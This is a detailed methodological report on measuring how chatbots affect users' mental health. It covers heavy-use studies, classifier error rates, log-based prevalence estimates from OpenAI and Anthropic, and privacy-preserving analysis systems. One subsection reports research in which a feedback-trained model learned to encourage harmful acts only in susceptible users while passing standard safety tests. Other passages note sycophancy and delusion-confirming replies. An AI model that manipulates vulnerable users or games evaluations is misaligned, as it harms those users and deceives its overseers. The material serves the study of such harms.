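The best evidence on how concentrated emotional use is comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The study used classifiers (models that label text) to detect emotional cues, such as expressions of affection or requests for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, the majority of these users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Because the sample included only heavy users, these figures don't show how concentrated emotional use is across the whole platform.

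Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial that 981 people completed. The participants who used ChatGPT longest socialised less by the end and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. However, participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, and those who socialised little at the start tended to use it more. Total usage time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much participants' socialising changed (a correlation of −0.22).

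Later studies differ on which kind of heavy use matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI. The result for account age (p = 0.021) would narrowly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing two traits. All participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial couldn't compare heavy users with very light ones. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of self-reported dependence in young adults, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time are better indicators than session length.

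These studies measure different outcomes, so they may all be right. But an investigator who defines the susceptible group by daily minutes could miss people they would have found by using account age.

Other candidates are traits people had before using a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues expect greater risk in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in people with social anxiety or insecure attachment, who may prefer a companion that never rejects them. They infer this from what psychologists know about these conditions, not from measured differences in harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which people with small offline networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and such use was associated with lower well-being. The association doesn't show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

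### Identifying the group before the outcome

The investigator has to define the group by something that precedes the outcome. Suppose a study finds that people who chatted with a chatbot all night had more psychotic episodes the following week. Sleeplessness is often an early sign of psychosis, so the illness may have caused the chatting. People's use also changes over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. Grouping people by their use at the end of a study therefore groups them partly by how the chatbot affected them.

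A diagnosis recorded before the person's first conversation avoids this problem. Non-users can also have the diagnosis, so an investigator can compare users and non-users who have it. But people who have never used ChatGPT can't be emotionally attached to it, so to study attachment an investigator would have to compare attached users with each other, for example before and after a change of model.

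If no existing record identifies the members, the investigator has to screen for them. Finding 80,000 members of a 1% group means screening 8 million users, if the screening test makes no mistakes. That is still a fiftieth of the 400 million person-years needed to compare all users.

Conversation data are far from providing such a test. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compares users with higher and lower scores on a depression questionnaire. Those with higher scores did 14.2% of their chatting between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for the others, and sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined, against 5.3%. Despite these average differences, many individuals in the two groups are similar on these measures.

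Selecting users by a weak marker of this kind can require more data than using no marker. Suppose the susceptible 1% score 0.4 standard deviations higher on the marker, and the investigator selects the top 10% of users. The selected group includes only 19% of the susceptible users, who make up 1.9% of the group. The relative risk in the group is about 1.04. Detecting this increase takes about 11,000 background events, fewer than the original 40,000, but only a tenth of the events occur in the selected group. The investigator would therefore have to screen about 1.1 billion person-years, nearly three times what a simple comparison of all users would need.

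Testing many possible groups produces false findings, but correcting for this requires few additional events when the relative risk is large. With a Bonferroni correction for a thousand groups, detecting a relative risk of 3 requires about 24 background events, up from 8. It is harder to ensure that the affected group is among those tested.

Small groups can also disappear from studies that follow people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being. A susceptible 1% would have been about 12 people in the first survey, and only four or five in the second if they returned at the average rate. If harm made them less likely to return, there would have been even fewer. The analysis includes a correction for dropout,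 but any correction relies on assumptions about why people left.

### Gains and losses that cancel

The average can also be near zero when a chatbot helps some users and harms others, because excess cases are a net figure. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user already has, with good results for some and bad for others. Interviews can show that both kinds of experience occur, but not how common each is.

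Zhao and colleagues asked the people who gave up AI for two weeks how their social interactions had changed. About 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed result. AI use may have kept some people in the first group from seeing others, and may have helped some in the last group. But social lives change in any two weeks, and without a comparison group these percentages can't show whether giving up AI caused the changes.

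Even a perfect experiment can't determine exactly how many people a product harms. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the *fraction negatively affected*, the share of people who have a bad outcome with some change and would have had a good one without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. If half of users click on a link under either of two designs, switching designs might affect nobody, or it might make half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

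The data do limit what fraction of people could have been harmed. Let b0 be the share of people with the bad outcome without the AI system and b1 the share with it. The fraction harmed is at least b1 − b0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of b1 and 1 − b0. For a rare outcome, the upper limit is b1. So if the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users matched the background rate, the chatbot might have caused none of the 108,000 expected deaths a year. It might also have caused all of them and prevented 108,000 others. That is extremely implausible, but knowing the two rates, however precisely, isn't enough to rule it out.

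Sorting people by known traits narrows the range. Suppose the overall rate is 10 per 100,000 a year with or without the chatbot, but using it raises the rate to 12 in one half of users and lowers it to 8 in the other. Among 1.2 billion users, the chatbot must have caused at least 12,000 cases a year, although the total has not changed. For rare outcomes, sorting usually raises only the lower limit. The upper limit stays at b1 unless some trait predicts the outcome so well that a group's risk approaches one half.

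### Measures that respond to a few large changes

For a trait measured on a scale, an investigator can look beyond the average by counting the people who cross a clinical threshold or by comparing the spread of scores. A large change in a few people widens the spread, while an equal change in everyone shifts the scores without affecting their spread.

The table uses the earlier example of mood scores on a bell curve, where anyone more than two standard deviations (SD) above the average receives a diagnosis. It gives the number of people needed per group to detect three effects with 80% power.

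| Effect on mood scores | Comparing averages | Counting diagnoses | Comparing spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone worsens by 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 290,000 | Not detectable |
| 1% worsen by 2 SD | 40,000 | 17,000 | 22,000 |
| 1% worsen by 2 SD and 1% improve by 2 SD | Not detectable | 19,000 | 5,600 |

The first two effects move the average by the same amount, but the even shift adds only 4.8% to the number of diagnoses, while the concentrated one adds 21% because half of the people it affects end up past the threshold. Counting diagnoses therefore works better than comparing averages when the harm is concentrated, though it works worse when the harm is even. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of harm to expect should plan for both.

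The figures for spread assume that the effect doesn't depend on a person's starting score. A chatbot that cheered up the saddest users and depressed the happiest would narrow the spread. If it also harmed a few people badly, the spread might not change.

Threshold counts have a weakness of their own. Someone who moves from just below the line to just above it counts as a new case, while someone already above it who gets much worse does not. Investigators can add a count of *reliable deterioration*, meaning any worsening too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation. A common criterion is a change of more than

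1.96 × √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations,

where r is the questionnaire's reliability, the share of variation in scores that isn't measurement error. With r = 0.8 the change must exceed 1.24 standard deviations. Even then, about 2.5% of people whose mood had not changed would appear to deteriorate.

Real changes in mood add to this. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a UK trial of chatbot advice in which about 6–8% of participants per condition showed threshold crossing and reliable deterioration. Rates were similar among people who had only discussed their hobbies. Detecting a rise from 7% to 8% would take about 11,000 people per group.

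Without a comparison group, counts of how many people changed can be badly misleading. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. In the trial by Phang and colleagues, participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, and those who socialised most tended to socialise less. The researchers suggested this effect as a possible explanation, but someone who saw only the second group might have blamed the chatbot for the decline.

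### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In the examples so far, the chatbot behaves the same way with everyone, and some people are more easily harmed. A model can also learn to behave differently with the people who are easiest to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another copy of the model. In one setting, the users sought therapy-like support and wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users rewarded the model for encouraging them, while the others rewarded sound advice.

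Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the trained model scored no differently from the original.

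Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the test scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Reading individual conversations would work better here than averaging scores. If the model encouraged every susceptible user, a random sample of 150 therapy-like conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case of this. In a general-purpose product where one conversation in fifty resembled therapy, the same chance would require a sample of about 7,500 conversations. A reader or an automated judge would also have to recognise the harm. Williams and colleagues found that language models could do this when the encouragement was blatant, but sometimes missed subtler manipulation.

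They tested no real users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that deployed models have since shown the broader tendency to please, citing updates that OpenAI withdrew because they made ChatGPT too flattering. Those withdrawals are evidence that training for approval can go wrong in a real product, but they don't show that the product singled out susceptible users. Flattery that reaches everyone is much easier to notice, since any user can complain about it.

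## Counting signs of harm in conversation logs

The companies that run chatbots store what their users write, so they can look for signs of harm without waiting for a diagnosis or a death. Because nobody could read hundreds of millions of conversations, an investigator takes a sample of them, has a cheap model discard the irrelevant conversations, and has a more capable model grade the rest. They then count the conversations above some grade and, ideally, correct the count for the models' mistakes. Each of these steps can change the result by more than a thinly spread harm would.

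### OpenAI's figures

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show each of three signs of harm in a given week. The last column below applies these rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, assuming the rates have stayed the same.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
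| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap.

The 840,000 users in the first row are nearly 140 times the 6,100 first episodes of psychosis we would expect each week among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's count is larger because it also includes mania, people who have been ill for years, people with only possible signs, and people flagged by mistake. This makes it a poor substitute for a count of new cases. If ChatGPT doubled the rate of first episodes, and every new patient showed signs in their chats, OpenAI's count would rise by only 0.7% in the first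 week. If each patient kept showing signs for ten weeks, the rise would eventually reach about 7%.

OpenAI warns that because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that its later measurements may not be comparable with these. The post doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) or specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of ratings, but they were rating whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users showed signs of illness.

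The newer OpenAI figures that reached the press in October 2026 measure usage time and model behavior instead. The company's first report on teenagers found that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Such a score can show that a model has improved, but not how many users are in distress. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues also point out in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) that nobody knows how closely the language in simulated test sets matches that of real users.

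The definition of a sign matters even more than its date. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% of conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, had any mental health content. Two companies with identical users could therefore publish very different rates if they chose different definitions.

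### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, is the most detailed public example of the whole procedure. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. They call it "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

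The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales each measured one kind of disempowerment, and the other four measured factors that might increase the risk of it, such as attachment to the AI or a personal crisis.

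Sharma and colleagues rate conversations for false beliefs on a scale they call reality distortion potential. A "severe" rating means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. This was the most common severe form of disempowerment, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe user vulnerability was more common, at roughly one conversation in 300.

The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was under 1%. The overall rate depends on what people use Claude for. If half of the software conversations moved to a separate coding product, the rate among the rest would rise by up to a quarter, even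 if Claude treated everyone the same as before.

To test the screening model, Sharma and colleagues ran the full grading on 5,000 conversations. The screener had dropped about 12% of those that the larger model graded moderate or severe on any scale. But users had rated all 5,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the screener kept about 22% of them, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations. The share of moderate or severe cases it drops in ordinary use could be quite different.

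Sharma and colleagues tested the grading model against one person, who rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales. The model matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. But an error of one level is enough to turn a moderate conversation into a severe one. The study analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, of which 1,140 were graded severe and about 6,000 moderate. If the model had mistakenly graded a tenth of 6,000 moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 1,140. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule this out, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

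The large differences between topics are probably real, since a small error rate would be unlikely to produce them. But relationship conversations contain more of the emotional language that could mislead a classifier, and the validation results are not broken down by topic.

User ratings would have been a poor alternative. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A company watching for falling satisfaction would therefore notice no problem, and might even see an improvement. Ratings were lower only when users had visibly come to regret something, such as sending a message that Claude had written for them. Users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's help gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because they still held the belief.

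### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million users, 700 show signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, which is about 1,000 people. In total it flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of the users it flags show signs.

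The table shows how strongly this depends on specificity. Its last column gives the increase in flags if the true number of users with signs of harm rose by 10%.

| Specificity | Users flagged | Flags that are right | Rise in flags if true signs rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.06% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.163% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 86% | 8.6% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.93%, since otherwise false flags alone would exceed 0.07%. But at exactly 99.93%, every flag could be false. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people send messages each week suggesting emotional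 dependence or plans for self-harm, but the actual number depends on an error rate that OpenAI didn't publish in the post.

A constant error rate would dilute the trend but leave it readable. However, the error rate can change. If the specificity in the example slips from 99.9% to 99.89%, the share of users flagged rises by 6% with no change in the users, while a 5% rise in true signs would increase it by only 1.9%.

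Something as ordinary as a new slang phrase or a popular role-playing game could cause such a slip. One of Sharma and colleagues' scales was supposed to detect users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged users who did the reverse and told Claude to call them "Master". If that kind of role-play had become more popular, the count would have risen.

Changes in how much people write can have a larger effect. If a company flags a user whenever any message in the week looks worrying, each extra message adds a chance of a false flag. Suppose false flags per user rose by 50%, as daily messages did over users' first six months on ChatGPT. The share of users flagged in the example would then rise from 0.163% to 0.213%, an increase of 31%, even though nobody was doing any worse. Counting conversations or messages avoids this problem, but then a few heavy users can dominate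 the result. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reduced a sample of a million conversations to about 639,000 from different users.

### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered from the flagged share. Let p be the true share of cases, q the share flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from true cases and from non-cases, so

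q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which takes its name from the researchers who published it in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which returns the true 0.07%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates put into it are accurate. If specificity has fallen to 99.89% but the investigator still uses 99.9%, the corrected share comes out at 0.081%, which is 16% too high. The flags themselves rose by only 6%, so the correction has made the false trend worse, because it subtracts a fixed number of false flags and attributes the rest to real cases. Sensitivity matters much less. If it fell from 90% to 85% unnoticed, the corrected share would be about 6% too low.

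McBain and colleagues' study shows how badly the correction can go wrong. They tested their classifier on 370 conversations that two people had also labelled, and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. With the 4.90% of conversations that met their broad definition, the formula gives

(0.049 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ −0.1%.

A negative share is impossible, and the error rates used to calculate it probably don't apply to the definition behind the 4.90%. If they did, false flags alone could account for the whole 4.90%. The published accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 test conversations, or nearly 14%, which is much too far above 4.90% to be chance. Either the test used a looser standard or the 370 weren't typical. Correcting a rate requires error rates for exactly the same definition, in the same kind of conversations.

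The human labels also contain errors. McBain and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on 22 of the 370 conversations, or 6%, and a third person settled the disagreements. That rate is acceptable when one conversation in ten shows the sign being counted, but it is about 85 times the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. Reviewers might disagree less about such severe signs.

Measuring specificity accurately enough takes a very large number of labels. An investigator would need about 384,000 users confirmed as non-cases to estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points. Correcting a flagged share accurately enough to detect a 1% change in true signs would take about 97 million.

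Checking a sample of the flags takes much less work. If people review a sample of flagged users and find that 39% are true cases, multiplying the total number of flags by 0.39 gives the number of true cases that the classifier caught. An investigator comparing two periods this way could detect a 10% change in true cases by reviewing about 2,500 flags from each period. Detecting a 1% change would take about 250,000 from each, which is expensive but conceivable if the company has permission to let people read the conversations.

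But checking flags doesn't reveal the cases that the classifier missed, so the comparison works only if sensitivity stays the same. Missed cases are hard to find because they are scattered among all the unflagged users. In the example, about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case, so finding a hundred by random review would mean reading the chats of about 1.4 million people. An investigator can find them with less reading by focusing on conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but will then learn little about cases that the classifier rated as completely ordinary.

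MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes a review of 800 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash's safety classifier had flagged 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and found 80 that were high-risk, so the classifier caught at most 85% of the high-risk conversations in this set, even if all 456 flags were right. But the article reports only three false negatives, or 0.38% of the 800 conversations, because Ash had responded appropriately in the other 77. That rate is a reasonable measure of how often the product failed, but someone who used it to correct a count of users in distress would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed almost none of them.

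### Comparing two periods

Even with a perfect classifier, the measured rate would vary by chance. Two samples the size of Sharma and colleagues' would each contain about 1,140 severe conversations, so the smallest detectable relative change in the 0.076% rate would be about 12%. To detect a 1% change, each sample would need about 158,000 severe conversations, and therefore about 200 million conversations in total.

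These figures hold only if conversations are independent. If each person who had severe conversations had three of them, the minimum detectable change with 1.5 million conversations would be about 20% instead of 12%. A sample from one week in December may also differ from one in June because people's moods and topics change with the season.

A large chatbot could have 200 million conversations in two days, based on the figure of 100 million a day that Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration. Grading them would be expensive, but a company could probably afford it if it cared enough about the answer. It would be harder to keep the measurement stable to well within 1% while models, users and classifiers change.

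The longest published trend runs from late 2024 to late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated during that period. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, so the new models are an obvious possible cause.

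But the rise was gradual, over several months, while a change of model should have produced a sharper jump. Sharma and colleagues also found that users' conversations had shifted towards riskier topics. This shift can explain at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Signs of vulnerability in users became more common too. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

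Better models could have caused part of the rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about bad code and 40 have disempowerment potential. If a new model halves the coding complaints, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 40 make up 5.7% of them instead of 4%, a 43% increase. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the trend to any one cause, and their data don't support a firmer conclusion.

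Ordinary traffic would not have this problem with ratings, but it would still have the others. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who thinks people who use a chatbot for everything else naturally drift into talking to it about their lives. If she is right, signs of distress per user would rise the longer people used a chatbot, even if their mental health stayed the same.

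A company can at least remove the changes in its counts that come from its own tools. When it introduces a new classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and use the difference to make the earlier and later counts comparable. It can also keep a fixed set of old conversations, with users' permission, and grade them again with each new classifier. Freezing the classifier isn't enough, because a new model may write in a style that changes the classifier's error rate. In a separate experiment with invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that their grader's verdicts on identical advice changed depending on whether the response included a phrase like "but you know best". A model that learned to add such phrases would look safer even if its advice stayed the same.

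Anthropic's study of personal guidance instead compared models on the same conversations, so a change in users can't explain the difference between them. The company selected real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the beginning of each to several models, and graded how they continued. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, though choosing conversations where earlier models had failed somewhat favours the newer model. The difference is also far larger than the small shifts in error rates discussed above. It shows that the model's replies changed, which is easier to establish than whether its users are better off.

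### What the logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted in ways inconsistent with their values in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably lower bounds. If someone sends a message Claude wrote and loses a friend over it, the count includes that harm only if they return to the same conversation and mention it. Logs don't include diagnoses or deaths, so researchers can't use them to determine how many flagged users later became ill.

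Users who leave also disappear from the logs. If a tenth of the people with signs of psychosis became too ill to use the chatbot, or their families took it away, the share of users with signs would fall by about 10%, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. An investigator could avoid this mistake by picking a group of users at the start and recording who stops using the chatbot, but would need another source to find out why.

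Harm that builds up over many sessions, such as the drift in beliefs that Dohnány and colleagues describe, does not show up in single transcripts either. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations one at a time and could not follow users from one to the next. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues for assessing the mental health safety of chatbots by trajectories instead of end points. A company could do this with its own logs by comparing each user's recent conversations with their earlier ones, although that means linking months of highly personal messages to one person.

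Linked or not, the logs can't be used to tell what would have happened without the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges this about its guidance study, where it couldn't tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. A message about suicidal thoughts might come from someone the chatbot has made worse, or from someone who already felt just as bad and has finally told somebody. If the chatbot got better at helping people in distress and more of them came to it as a result, the rate of flagged users would rise. A chatbot that treated such users coldly might drive them away and so have a lower rate.

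## What privacy protection costs in sensitivity

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so companies restrict who can read the logs and what anyone may publish from them. Some of these protections barely affect an investigator's ability to detect harm, but others hide the small, scattered patterns needed to find harm that is spread thinly across users.

### How Clio summarises conversations

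Anthropic built a system called Clio so that its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to group the answers into clusters. A larger model then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster, based on 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. The same model arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down.

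This cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. Detecting a 1% change in severe reality distortion potential would take 200 million conversations in each sample, and summarising them at that rate would cost about $100,000 per sample.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the small model to leave names and other identifying details out of its summaries. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It instructs the larger model to keep private details out of the cluster descriptions, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

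Tamkin and colleagues don't claim a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which they say is difficult to give for free text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later extracted private information from Clio-style summaries, using a local copy of the system and invented target conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84%. These results are good for broad topics, which each made up about 5% of the first test. But a sign of harm present in 0.07% of conversations would have appeared in only about 14 of the 19,476, and Clio could have missed all of them and still scored 94%.

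Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic (2026) has run a pilot in which outside researchers used it for their own studies.

### What minimum sizes hide

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size that each group of outside researchers received, about 190 would have severe reality distortion potential at the rate that Sharma and colleagues found. If Clio dropped any group of fewer than 50 conversations, it would keep these 190 as a single group. But if an investigator divided them evenly among ten topics or ten languages, each group would have 19 conversations and Clio would drop all ten. The investigator could report that the problem exists but not where it is concentrated.

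Minimum sizes can also produce a false trend. If a group has 45 conversations one month and 55 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the published figures jump from nothing to 55. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Some topics may then vanish from its reports even if people discuss them as often as before.

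A harm scattered over many topics may never form a cluster. Clio groups conversations by the model's answers to a question about each one. If the question is what the user asked for, a conversation in which Claude encourages a delusion while helping with a tax return ends up among the tax returns. If the 190 conversations were scattered over 2,500 clusters of 100 conversations each, at most one cluster in 13 would contain any of them, and such a cluster would typically contain one alongside 99 ordinary conversations. The larger model looks for the theme that most of the conversations share, so its descriptions would leave out the harm even though every cluster would pass the minimum size.

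Clio does much better when many accounts do the same thing. It revealed a group of automated accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the requests were similar enough to form a large cluster. But conversations that slightly worsen people's moods may have no subject or wording in common.

An investigator can get around the scattering by asking about the harm directly, for example whether Claude confirmed a belief that seemed delusional, and counting the answers across all topics. Anthropic recommends such fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and advises against using the sizes of open-ended clusters, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The question also needs an option such as "nothing notable", because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation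 will name one even when there is none. The investigator also has to think of the harm in advance, whereas Clio's main attraction was that it could reveal uses and harms nobody had thought of.

The published accuracy figures don't cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. Anthropic points out that the original tests were on conversation topics, and that nobody validated these other questions.

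Tamkin and colleagues report that, for safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised employees trace results back to accounts. So the loss of detail mainly affects outside researchers and the public.

### A formal guarantee and its price

Minimum sizes don't always keep small numbers secret. In Anthropic's example, a report on a cluster of 100 conversations gives "low" frustration in 70% and "medium" in 29%, so anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation was "high". *Differential privacy* prevents a published result from depending much on any one record, by adding random noise. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

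Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with higher values giving weaker protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If we ignore δ, one record can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does a similar job to Clio with this guarantee. Urania groups conversations using a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model labels a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. If no keyword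 fits a harm, the description is very unlikely to mention it.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
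| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The cluster sizes and the keyword list each use a further ε of 1, and adding these brings the total to about 5 even at the "high privacy" setting. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the tightest. Liu and colleagues mostly blame the clustering method, which finds fewer usable cluster centres as the noise increases. They couldn't determine which topics disappeared, though small ones seem the most likely.

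A reader might not notice the missing topics, because a description can be clear and accurate about its own cluster even when most of the other topics are gone. When another language model compared descriptions from the two systems, it chose Urania's in 62–70% of cases, including at the setting that lost 92% of the topics.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, starts from a list of questions that analysts want answered. A model identifies the attributes of a conversation that the questions concern, such as its subject or the user's purpose. SHIP then builds a tree of categories for each attribute and assigns every conversation to categories in these trees. It publishes the trees and an artificial table. The table's rows don't describe real conversations, but its totals and the relationships between its attributes approximate those in the real data.

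On WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations, a model that saw only SHIP's output at ε = 1 answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, compared with 6.0% when it saw only Urania's. The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for this kind of question, while Urania is for open-ended exploration. SHIP did no better under the weaker privacy setting of ε = 10 (58.7%), so its remaining errors probably come less from the noise than from reducing conversations to categories.

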